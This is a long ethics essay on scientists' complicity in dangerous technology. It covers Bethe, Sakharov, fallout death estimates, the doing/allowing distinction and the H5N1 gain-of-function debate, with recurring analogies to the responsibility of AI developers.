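That summer Bethe started working on the bomb himself, hoping to prove that nobody could make one. The laws of physics are the same in both countries, so a convincing proof would have protected each from the other. For a while this looked possible. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's group had made mistakes in its calculations and that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi then found further difficulties, and Bethe was delighted.

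Bethe's plan had a weakness, because showing that one design will fail does not show that every design will, and people who study why a weapon fails may learn how to make it work. In the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam came up with a completely different design, which surprised Bethe about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939. He endorsed it that June. He then led the theoretical work on megaton weapons and, according to Garwin and Gottfried, spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953. In 1954 he still considered the hydrogen bomb a calamity and thought the United States should have tried for an agreement first, but he also believed that "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win it".

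He gave another reason in an interview that Lee Edson published in 1968: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." He also mentioned the Korean War, which began in June 1950, and his hope of being a force for disarmament inside Los Alamos. He said it had all seemed quite logical, "but sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

Bethe may have held each of these views at a different time, but he could not rely on all of them at once. If somebody else would have done the work just as well, his effort could not have helped much in the race. And if he was there to prove the bomb impossible, or to argue for disarmament, he was doing something that a more enthusiastic replacement would not have done. He did at least keep saying that the result was terrible, which puts him close to Walzer's idea of dirty hands.

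Oppenheimer changed his mind at about the same time. In 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Of the atomic bomb, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it after you have succeeded. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he admitted under cross-examination that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it.

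Oppenheimer could have defended himself better by arguing, as Bethe did, that if the new design was so good, Soviet physicists would probably find it too, which changed the strategic position. But his own words suggest that his moral objection had depended partly on the bomb not working very well, even though an elegant design does not make a weapon of genocide more acceptable.

### What waiting would have risked

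Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, later estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He published the estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed that the Americans held back and the Soviets did not.

The United States tested the new design in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb containing some fusion fuel in August 1953, but it was probably weaker than the largest American fission bomb, which had a yield of half a megaton. The Soviets first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York thought American restraint would probably have delayed that test by two or three years, because the Soviets would not have known that a far better design existed and would have had no fallout from an American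 test to analyse. In his "worst plausible" case, they still tested it in November 1955. In both cases, he expected the Soviet test of August 1953 to alarm the United States into a crash programme, which would have had much better computers than the real programme had in 1950.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
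| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the Soviets would have been only about five months ahead. York did not think such a short lead would matter, since a country usually needs several years after a first test to build a large stockpile, and the United States had more factories and plenty of fission bombs. He concluded that the usual belief that this would have been a disaster was "almost surely wrong". At best, neither country would have had the weapon by the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might have agreed to ban it. York gave this outcome much less than an even chance, but thought it worth a small risk.

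York knew how the race had turned out, but in 1949 Strauss could reasonably fear that the Soviets were years ahead. Bethe answered that a hydrogen bomb needs a good fission bomb to set it off, so anyone could have predicted the shortest possible Soviet timetable. He also argued that the Americans would not have been defenceless if only the Soviets had had hydrogen bombs. According to published figures, which he could not confirm, the Americans could have dropped 1,000 half-megaton fission bombs on the Soviet Union in 1954.

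If York is right, Teller was correct that the weapon would come eventually, but the American programme probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years. That counts against the people who built the American bomb, even if they were right that Stalin would never have given up the weapon.

### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams invented a character who faces a choice like Bethe's. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. If George refuses, the post will go to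 a man who has no such scruples and will push the research harder.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the post. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. If the work made him miserable, the utilitarian would weigh his misery against those gains.

Williams thought this answer was wrong, and it especially troubled him that utilitarians find it obvious. They hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so another man's enthusiasm for weapons becomes a reason for George to abandon the convictions he lives by. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what he cares about most deeply. But he did not think integrity always comes first. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty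 captives but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other. Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

Critics reply that integrity is a poor guide, since the other chemist may have as much of it as George. The weapon's victims would also get little comfort from knowing that George had refused to work on it while a faster chemist finished it. Still, no one would accept a hired killer's excuse that his client had another killer waiting, because he killed the victim even if the victim would have died anyway.

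The utilitarian case also depends on how much George contributes and what the other chemist does instead. George slows the research only if he does less than the other chemist would. Bethe, by contrast, cooperated by his own account "to the best of my ability", and he was one of the ablest theorists alive. A more enthusiastic but less gifted physicist in his place might have delayed the bomb. And if the other chemist finds similar work elsewhere after George takes the post, two people are developing weapons instead of one.

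Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People who say this sometimes mean that their own share of the harm is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Their consciences trouble them, so on a later raid each bandit takes one bean from every villager instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when nobody can perceive it. Most of the hundreds of scientists and technicians who prepared the 1951 fusion tests were in the bandits' position, since each contributed a little to something they made possible together.

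At other times people mean that somebody else would do the same thing in their place. Glover accepted that refusing may then achieve nothing directly, so any case for refusing that is based on results has to rest on side effects, such as the refusal's influence on other people. He was suspicious of anyone who would let others suffer to keep his own moral record clean.

### When somebody else would do it

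A refusal can matter even when a replacement is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist would bring a weapon forward by ten weeks. If she refuses, the laboratory has an 80% chance of finding somebody who would bring it forward by eight. Without her, the weapon would arrive an expected 6.4 weeks sooner (0.8 × 8), so her joining speeds it up by another 3.6 weeks. She would be right to say that somebody else would probably do the work, but more than a third of the ten weeks still depends on her decision.

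If the replacement is more zealous and would bring the weapon forward by 12 weeks, the expected speedup without her is 9.6 weeks, so she still speeds up the weapon slightly by joining. She would slow it down only if the chance of a replacement were above about 83%. George's older colleague says he knows who will get the job, but people in real life can rarely be so sure.

How easy it was to replace someone at Los Alamos depended on the stage of the work. After the war the theoretical division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight, and Bethe thought manpower was perhaps the scarcest resource of those years. By 1950 the laboratory needed an idea more than it needed people. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that extra staff could not have sped up the work that year, and he called Teller's discovery a stroke of genius. Once Teller had made it, he was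 much easier to replace. He walked out in September 1951 after quarrelling over the test date and the staff, and his colleagues finished the work without him and exploded the first device on schedule. The Soviet bomb of 1955 seems to have used a similar idea, so Teller and Ulam would only have gained the world some time by keeping theirs to themselves. By York's account, that time might have been valuable.

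Scientists were also harder to replace as a group than as individuals. The Commission told Truman that an all-out programme needed the scientific community's support, which it might not get unless leading scientists backed the policy. Any one physicist could say that a colleague would take his place, but that would not have been true if enough of them had refused. Too few did, and the number of theorists at Los Alamos rose from 22 to 35 during 1950.

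Whether a refusal spreads depends partly on who refuses and who hears about it. Bethe's public objection gave less famous scientists a reason to stay away, and his later return gave them a reason to join, though nobody knows how many followed him either way. In 1995 he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, and wrote that individuals could influence events "by withholding their skills". That is hard to reconcile with his remark that somebody else would have done the work. But by then the Cold War was over and he was appealing to every country, so a scientist who listened to him would not have given a rival country an advantage.

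AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company would not pay that much for someone it could easily replace, so researchers at that level can't plausibly say that their refusal would change nothing, though a more ordinary engineer might. They could argue, like George's older colleague, that a less careful person would get the job. In that case they should be able to say what they do differently from that person, and whether he would just work for a competitor instead. A safety researcher whom the company could quickly replace with someone just as good adds little to the danger by working there, but also does little to reduce it.

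## Soviet physicists, the hydrogen bomb and deaths from testing

Hans Bethe kept his job at Cornell after turning down work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but a Soviet physicist who refused weapons work under Stalin could lose his laboratory or his freedom. Soviet scientists still behaved very differently from one another, and some believed in the bomb as sincerely as Edward Teller did. Their bomb tests also harmed people, nearly all of them strangers whom nobody will identify. Andrei Sakharov, who designed many of the bombs, estimated how many victims there would be.

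### What refusal cost

Pyotr Kapitsa, who later won a Nobel Prize, had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934. The Soviet government did not let him return to Cambridge and gave him an institute in Moscow instead. In August 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former chief of secret police.

That autumn Kapitsa wrote to Stalin twice, asking to leave the project. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score. Stalin released him in December. Beria later asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa, which would almost certainly have led to Kapitsa's death. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." In August 1946 Stalin dismissed Kapitsa from his institute, and for years Kapitsa did what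 experiments he could at his country house. He got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin's death.

Kapitsa's letters don't support his reputation in the West for having refused on moral grounds to build the bomb. He objected to Beria's bullying and to copying the Americans, and he wanted to look for a cheaper and quicker route to a Soviet bomb. Beria spread the story that Kapitsa did not want to work on the bomb, to make him look unpatriotic. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that Kapitsa may not even have wanted to resign, and that his threat to do so was a way of asking for more control. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, recalled in *Time* that Kapitsa turned down military research because scientists, like artists, want people to talk about their work. Yet at his country house Kapitsa had studied how to shoot down aircraft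 and missiles with beams of energy.

Lev Landau, one of the best theorists in the country, disliked the work far more but kept doing it. The secret police had arrested him in 1938 and held him for a year, until Kapitsa vouched for him. They went on watching him through informers and hidden microphones. In the KGB's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957), he calls himself "an educated slave". By 1952 he had decided to do as little as possible on nuclear weapons, though he thought anyone who refused such work should be very careful about how they did it. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish, but that secret work gave him some influence.

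Stalin died that March. According to Russian Life (2009), Landau left the project immediately, saying he could now do so without fear. When a minister tried to bring him back in 1955, he talked his way out of it. The informers' reports fit what Landau did once it was safer to refuse, though informers are not reliable witnesses. According to the same file, he did his assigned work in good faith, so his reluctance may not have slowed the bomb much.

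### How far fear excuses

Criminal law often excuses people who act under duress, meaning a threat of death or serious injury that an ordinary person could not have resisted or escaped. English law makes an exception for murder, because it expects people to risk their own lives rather than take an innocent one. Making a weapon that other people might use is not murder, so duress could plausibly excuse Landau. He had already been in prison, and he left the weapons work as soon as the danger eased, which is good evidence that fear had kept him in it.

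Kapitsa's survival does not prove that refusing was safe. He was famous abroad, and Stalin may have protected him partly to show Beria who was in charge. Nobody could have counted on that protection in 1945. But the danger varied from person to person. Sakharov, then an unknown graduate student, declined invitations to join the atomic project in 1946 and 1947, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. He wanted to stay in fundamental physics, and he seems to have suffered no harm for refusing.

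Fear can excuse someone for building a bomb, though the bomb is just as dangerous. Landau therefore did not need to claim that his work made the world safer, and he never did. AI researchers in democracies can resign without being imprisoned, so they do need to justify their work that way.

### Sakharov and the balance of forces

In June 1948 the government assigned Igor Tamm, Sakharov's teacher, to help study a hydrogen bomb, and Tamm brought Sakharov with him. Sakharov could hardly have refused this time, but he soon came to believe in the work. In 1950 the two men moved to a secret weapons town that prisoners had built. Sakharov's ideas became the basis of the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953 and of its true hydrogen bomb of 1955, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

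Sakharov thought that neither side would dare to start a war if both had the hydrogen bomb, and he hoped, in words that Kantor quotes, that it would "never be used". In *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*, his friend the American physicist Sidney Drell quotes Sakharov's memoirs, which say he had no doubts about "the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon", both for his country and for the world's balance of power. Sakharov also believed that the great sacrifices a hungry country had made for the project, including the lives of prisoners, must not be wasted. This is a poor reason to continue, because past suffering cannot make a weapon worth having.

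Tamm returned to academic work after the 1953 test, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*. Sakharov stayed until 1968, and the state gave him its highest honours and a luxurious country house. In *Patriotic Work*, the biologist Max Perutz called the Sakharov of those years a "cold-blooded inventor". Sakharov's friends Susan Eisenhower and Roald Sagdeev were kinder in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, but they found no repentance for the bomb in his memoirs. They thought he felt closer to Teller than to Robert Oppenheimer.

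In his memoirs, Sakharov also considered what would have happened if the Americans had held back, as Oppenheimer's committee advised in 1949. He thought Stalin's government would have seen their restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way to exploit it. Sakharov knew that government far better than any American did, but in 1949 he was a junior physicist with no access to Stalin. He was also judging what the Soviets would have wanted, not how fast they could have built the bomb without an American test to learn from, so Herbert York's estimate of a delay of two or three years may still be right.

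### When both sides use the same argument

Lewis Strauss and Sakharov each wanted a hydrogen bomb for their own country because the other country might get one. Each side's work gave the other a reason to hurry. Physics Today prints a Soviet order to "marshal every effort" on the bomb tested in 1953. The order cites information that the Americans had tested similar devices as the reason.

An argument is not wrong just because an enemy can use it too. Two hostile countries that want only to deter each other can both succeed if both have hydrogen bombs. But there is also a balance if neither has the bomb, so Sakharov's argument supports matching a rival who is already building one but gives no reason to build one first.

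How much a rival's effort depends on one's own also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two rivals is 90% likely to build a weapon if the other builds it, but only 30% likely if the other openly stops. While both are building, each thinks the other is 90% likely to continue and concludes that stopping would be futile. The relevant figure is 30%, because each is deciding whether to stop. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the equivalent figure for the Soviet Union in 1949 was close to 100%. No AI company knows the figure for its competitors, because no leading company has stopped for long enough to find out.

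Deterrence is also a weak model for AI. A hydrogen bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, and fear of retaliation can stop that person. If the danger is a system that its own makers cannot control, a second company with a similar system deters nobody and adds another possible source of disaster.

### Counting the victims of fallout

The test of November 1955 killed a soldier in a collapsing trench and a small child in a collapsing building. Sakharov took these deaths hard. He then began to wonder about deaths from testing that nobody would notice, and taught himself enough genetics to estimate their number.

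At the time, American scientists were promoting a "clean" bomb that would get almost all its energy from fusion and leave little fallout. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, argued that no such bomb could be harmless. Every nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. People then absorb it from their food for thousands of years.

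His main assumption was that no dose of radiation is too small to do harm. A single hit can damage a gene, so he took the number of victims to be proportional to the total dose humanity receives, however thinly spread. About 2% of babies had hereditary illnesses, and he attributed 5% of those to natural radiation, which gives a person about 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation dose) over a lifetime. One roentgen would therefore cause a hereditary illness in about one baby in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10).

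A one-megaton explosion, equal to a million tonnes of TNT, would add 0.00075 roentgens in all over the life of the carbon-14. Sakharov expected the world's population to average 30 billion in that time:

30 billion × 0.00075 × 1/10,000 ≈ 2,200 hereditary illnesses

He tripled this to allow for cancers and other damage, which gave 6,600 victims per megaton. Radioactive strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000. For the 50 megatons he thought countries had already exploded, that meant 500,000 victims, counting illnesses as well as deaths.

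von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, checked these figures against modern ones. Sakharov's future population was probably three times too large, but he underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancel out. All atmospheric tests up to the last one in 1980 came to 440 megatons. Von Hippel estimates that their carbon-14 will cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses over thousands of years, while Sakharov's method gives about 3 million. Both estimates assume that harm stays proportional to dose even at tiny doses. No count of patients could confirm it, because cancer has so many other causes.

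Teller described the same kind of risk differently. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), which he wrote with Albert Latter, he estimated that fallout shortened the average life by about two days, and that smoking a pack of cigarettes a day shortened it a thousand times as much. Both descriptions can be true, since a tiny risk to each of billions of people still adds up to thousands of victims. Sakharov also rejected the comparison with car accidents, because cars improve people's lives and kill only when something goes wrong, usually through carelessness that a court can punish, while a nuclear test harms people even when it goes as planned. He wrote that the moral problem lay in the fact that nobody could punish this crime, and in "the defenselessness of future generations against our acts".

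### Protest from inside

Khrushchev approved publication of Sakharov's paper, which suited him because he had just suspended Soviet tests and the Americans had not. When Khrushchev decided to resume testing later in 1958, Sakharov persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear project, to argue against the decision, but Khrushchev refused to change it. In 1961 Sakharov objected to a new series of tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him at a banquet in front of other weapons scientists. "Leave politics to us," he said, adding that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

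Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb he had helped design, the most powerful ever exploded. By his estimate, a bomb of that size would have about 500,000 victims. The bomb's designers had replaced some of the uranium with lead to reduce the fallout, but this did not reduce the carbon-14, which accounted for 330,000 of the victims.

In 1962 Andrei Sakharov learned that the government planned to test two bombs of almost the same design. He thought the second test would teach the designers next to nothing, and he appealed to everyone he could, including Khrushchev. The test went ahead, and he put his head down on his desk and wept.

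The following year he urged the government to accept a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, and it did. Western governments had proposed such a ban before, and after the Cuban missile crisis both sides had other reasons to want one, so nobody can say how much difference his advice made. But even a small effect could have saved many lives. In 1961 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union together exploded 264 megatons, about 11 a month. If they had kept up that pace, each month without testing would have spared about 110,000 people by Sakharov's estimate. He would have had to bring the treaty forward by four to five months to offset the deaths from the 50-megaton bomb, assuming that nobody else would have designed it.

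This calculation treats harming people and failing to protect them as entries in the same account. Many philosophers think that is a mistake.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The distinction between doing and allowing separates causing a harm from failing to prevent it. Philippa Foot used two imagined rescues to show why it might matter. In one, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide and cannot stop to help someone in danger elsewhere. In the other, a man is trapped on the only road to the beach, and you can reach the five only by running him over. In both cases one person dies and five live, but most people would keep driving only in the first.

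Foot explained the difference by saying that the first driver lets an existing danger run its course, while the second starts a new one. She thought our right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than our right to be helped.

Warren Quinn argued that a person can do harm by choosing not to act. He imagined a train running on automatic control to rescue five people, with a man trapped on the track ahead. The driver could brake, but he lets the train run on because he wants it to reach the five. Quinn held that the driver is as much to blame as if he had steered the train himself, because the train is doing what he wants. The founder of an AI company would be in the same position if she saw one of her systems causing harm and left it running for the money it earned.

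Quinn justified the distinction by saying that a person's life and body belong to him. If other people were allowed to kill him whenever that did more good than harm, he would be a kind of common property. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), adds that our lives would not be our own either if we always had to give them up to meet other people's needs. On her account, we do harm when our conduct is part of the chain of events that leads to it, and we allow harm when we fail to break that chain.

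Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that nobody had found a version of the distinction that both sorts cases as people expect and explains why the difference should matter morally. Ventilators are a well-known difficulty. A doctor who switches one off at a dying patient's request seems to let the patient die, but a greedy nephew who sneaks in and presses the same switch seems to kill him. Woollard can reply that the nephew removes a protection he has no right to remove. That may be right, but the distinction then depends on people's entitlements as well as on what they cause.

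### Unknown victims and other people's decisions

A bomb test counts as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. The explosion makes carbon-14, which can reach a person's cells and cause cancer without anyone doing anything further. A man who fires blindly into a crowd kills whomever he hits, even if he never learns who it was. Each person's risk is tiny, but that makes no difference, because anyone who does fall ill suffers the whole disease. On Sakharov's figures, the carbon-14 from one megaton gives someone living soon after the test about one chance in 600 million of falling ill.

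It is less clear that Sakharov himself did the harm, since he designed bombs that other people decided to explode. Philosophers often treat this as enabling, or making it possible for someone else to do harm. Enabling harm usually seems less serious than doing it oneself, because the other person could have chosen differently. Khrushchev relied on that division of labour when he told the scientists to make bombs and leave the decisions to him. The division is a better defence against blame for a war than for fallout, because Sakharov could hope that no leader would use his bombs in a war, but he knew that the government would test them.

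### Five points against two

The founder in the invented example cuts the total risk from 20% to 18%, with 5 percentage points coming from her own system and 13 from others. If she stays out, she allows 2 points of risk she could have removed. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, causing 5 points of risk might be worse than allowing those 2 points to remain.

Suppose that a risk she creates counts *k* times as heavily as one she fails to prevent. The weighted risk is then 5*k* + 13 if she takes part and 20 if she stays out, so taking part is better only if *k* is below 1.4. Hardly anyone who accepts this distinction would set *k* that low, since most people would not kill one person to save two, or even five.

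But in Foot's example, the man on the road dies for the sake of five other people, whereas the founder endangers the same people she protects. She is more like a surgeon whose operation carries a 5% risk of death but cuts the patient's overall risk from 20% to 18%. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, though, and the founder has nobody's. The comparison also doesn't cover an AI disaster that harms only some people, or people who would otherwise have been safe.

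Some of her 5 points may also be cases of enabling, such as a terrorist using her system to make a virus. If the system itself attacks people, she can't blame it as she might blame the terrorist, because she trained it and set it running.

If the figures are right and everyone bears both risks, adding 5 points to remove 7 does not seem worse than standing aside. The distinction is still a reason for her to demand a margin. If *k* is 2, her presence would have to cut the risk from others by more than 10 points before she could add 5 of her own. That rule would be sensible if her estimates could easily be wrong by a few points. The second test of 1962 would fail the rule at any value of *k*, since by Sakharov's account the test protected nobody.

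### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in "The Paralysis Argument" (2021) that a strict ban on causing harm, such as a simple rule that nobody may ever do anything that could kill innocent people, would forbid almost everything. Even a drive to the shops slightly delays other people, which changes whom they meet and when they conceive their children. Over the centuries, some of the people born as a result will kill someone who would otherwise have lived. Others will save lives, but if harm counts for more than benefit, the lives saved do not make up for the deaths. Under such a ban, the safest course would be to do as little as possible, which is absurd.

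This is a good objection to a strict ban, but it does not show that an AI developer may ignore the risk she creates. The driver does not know whom her trip will harm, and it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. The founder can say how her system might kill people, and she puts the chance at 5%. A rule against creating large, foreseeable dangers would still let people drive to the shops. It would need exceptions, perhaps including one for people who actually lower the total risk.

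Another reply is that even a strict ban would not apply to most of an AI company's employees, because they only take part in a process that might kill people. This has some merit for an accountant, who starts no dangerous chain of events. It is less convincing for the researchers who train the system, because their work goes directly into what might kill people. Sakharov never ordered or fired a bomb, so he could also have said that he only took part. But according to von Hippel, he held himself personally responsible for the harm that Soviet fallout would do.

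## Making flu viruses more transmissible to prevent pandemics, and the doctrine of double effect

Sakharov never wanted anyone to fall ill from fallout, which was a by-product of testing bombs. In 2011 two teams of virologists announced that they had deliberately made a deadly bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. They hoped to help prevent a pandemic, and critics warned that the virus could escape and cause one. The doctrine of double effect says that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even where it would be wrong to aim at it. The doctrine helps less than one might expect in judging their work, because the virologists, like AI developers, meant to create the danger without aiming at any harm.

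### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. In the early 2000s it killed more than 60% of those known to have caught it, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, though doctors probably missed many mild cases. It rarely spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health funded both studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

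Fouchier told a conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An American advisory board asked both research groups to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It later approved revised papers, which journals published in full in 2012.

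Biologists call such work gain-of-function research, because it gives an organism an ability it lacked. Most of it is uncontroversial. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) point out in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* that such experiments helped to show that genes are made of DNA, and that drug makers produce insulin in cells that have gained the ability to make it. The dispute is about the small part of the field that makes dangerous pathogens better at spreading or killing.

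Supporters of the ferret studies argued that if health officials knew which mutations let H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for them in samples from birds and get an early warning. Manufacturers could start on a vaccine before the virus reached people. They also said the studies gave governments a reason to take H5N1 seriously, since the results suggested that it could become a pandemic virus without human help. This is a version of the risk-reduction argument with nature as the rival, in which scientists should study the virus first because nature may produce it anyway.

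### Whether the benefits were real

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Alison Galvani argued that the promised warning would come too late to be useful. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, involving over five million birds. The paper reports that the main American database received about 1,400 genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds over the same period, and that most were more than eight months old when they became available. Another bird flu, H7N9, was already infecting people in China and had spread between ferrets without being altered in a lab. Most of the country's live bird markets stayed open even so, and a list of worrying mutations would probably not have prompted a stronger response.

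They were no more hopeful about vaccines. They cited vaccine developers who rejected the claim, pointing out that scientists had developed many, if not all, vaccines without a detailed molecular understanding of how the disease spreads. A stockpile would also be useless if the next pandemic strain differed from the one in the laboratory, and the same mutation can have different effects in different strains.

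Lipsitch and Galvani added that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among humans. Two defenders of the research, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, replied that this doubt applies equally to the risk, since a virus that cannot spread among humans cannot start a pandemic. The reply is only half right, because both the benefit and the harm depend on ferrets resembling humans, but the benefit also depends on nature following roughly the same path as the laboratory.

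The studies did produce knowledge. Casadevall and others argued that only such experiments could show for certain that H5N1 could spread from mammal to mammal. But the case for taking the risk was that the research would save lives, and a scientifically valuable result may still save few.

### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, presents Fouchier's risk estimate alongside one that Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year of this work in one laboratory. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and concluded that each laboratory-year would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. The lower figure is the smaller death toll multiplied by the higher probability. Using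 the lower probability would give 200.

Fouchier started from the same data and calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The risk he calculated is between 3.3 million and 33 million times lower than theirs.

The probability in the first estimate has two inputs, both of which Lipsitch and Galvani also give. American laboratories at this level of security, the second highest, had about two infections among staff per 1,000 laboratory-years. The chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak was somewhere between 5% and 60%:

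0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% a year

0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.1% a year

Fouchier objected that figures for the average laboratory overstated the risk at his own. His staff worked under extra precautions and had been vaccinated against H5N1, and he argued that such measures made both an infection and its spread far less likely. Almost all of the gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about how much these measures reduce the risk.

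The death toll is also uncertain, which explains most of the width of the first estimate. If a third of the world's seven billion people caught the virus and 60% of them died, there would be 1.4 billion deaths. If the virus killed only one in 1,000 of those infected, the toll would be a little over 2 million. Flu viruses may become milder as they adapt to a new host, but this isn't guaranteed.

The risk reductions from separate safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has four safeguards and each stops 99 accidents in 100. If they fail independently, all four will fail together once in 100 million accidents. But a worker who hides a torn glove because he fears for his job might defeat all of them at once. If one accident in 1,000 is like that, the four safeguards together cut the risk by a factor of about 1,000, not 100 million.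 Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed Fouchier's figure, and a figure that small is credible only if the argument for it is almost certainly sound. If there were one chance in 1,000 that his reasoning was badly flawed, and the true risk in that case was one in 10,000 a year, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million a year, which is still small but 3,300 times what he claimed.

American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens and toxins filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. But many of these agents, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people, unlike a flu virus bred to spread through the air, so the record doesn't settle how dangerous the flu research is. Lipsitch and Galvani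 also mention the H1N1 flu that appeared in 1977 and circulated for three decades. Many scientists trace it to a laboratory accident, though others suspect a vaccine trial.

Even if Fouchier was right about Rotterdam, his paper could lead others to try similar work. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) report in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that twenty-two virologists soon announced that they wanted to do such work on H7N9. A careful laboratory adds to the danger if it inspires careless ones, just as the founder of the invented AI company adds to the danger from AI if she spurs on her rivals.

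### The American review

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It then ordered a review. The NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and asked the philosopher Michael Selgelid to analyse the ethics.

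According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Gryphon also estimated that the escape of a naturally occurring type of flu virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. It considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of an accidental pandemic per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
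|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory | 1 in 33 billion | Not part of his figure | At most 0.04, on the highest toll above |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the US | 0.002% to 0.1% | 4 to 80 million, for natural strains | 80 to 80,000 |

The figures in the last column for Fouchier and Gryphon come from multiplication, and Gryphon's enhanced strains might do more harm than its natural ones. Gryphon's figures cover a whole country and are still lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but they are thousands of times closer to those than to Fouchier's.

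Gryphon could not put numbers on the benefits because there was too little data, its managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told the advisory board. Officials therefore had to compare a number of deaths with a description of possible vaccines. The data on accidents was poor too. The field had argued for years about its accident rate without studying accidents properly. After finishing the assessment, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, called for basic research into laboratory safety.

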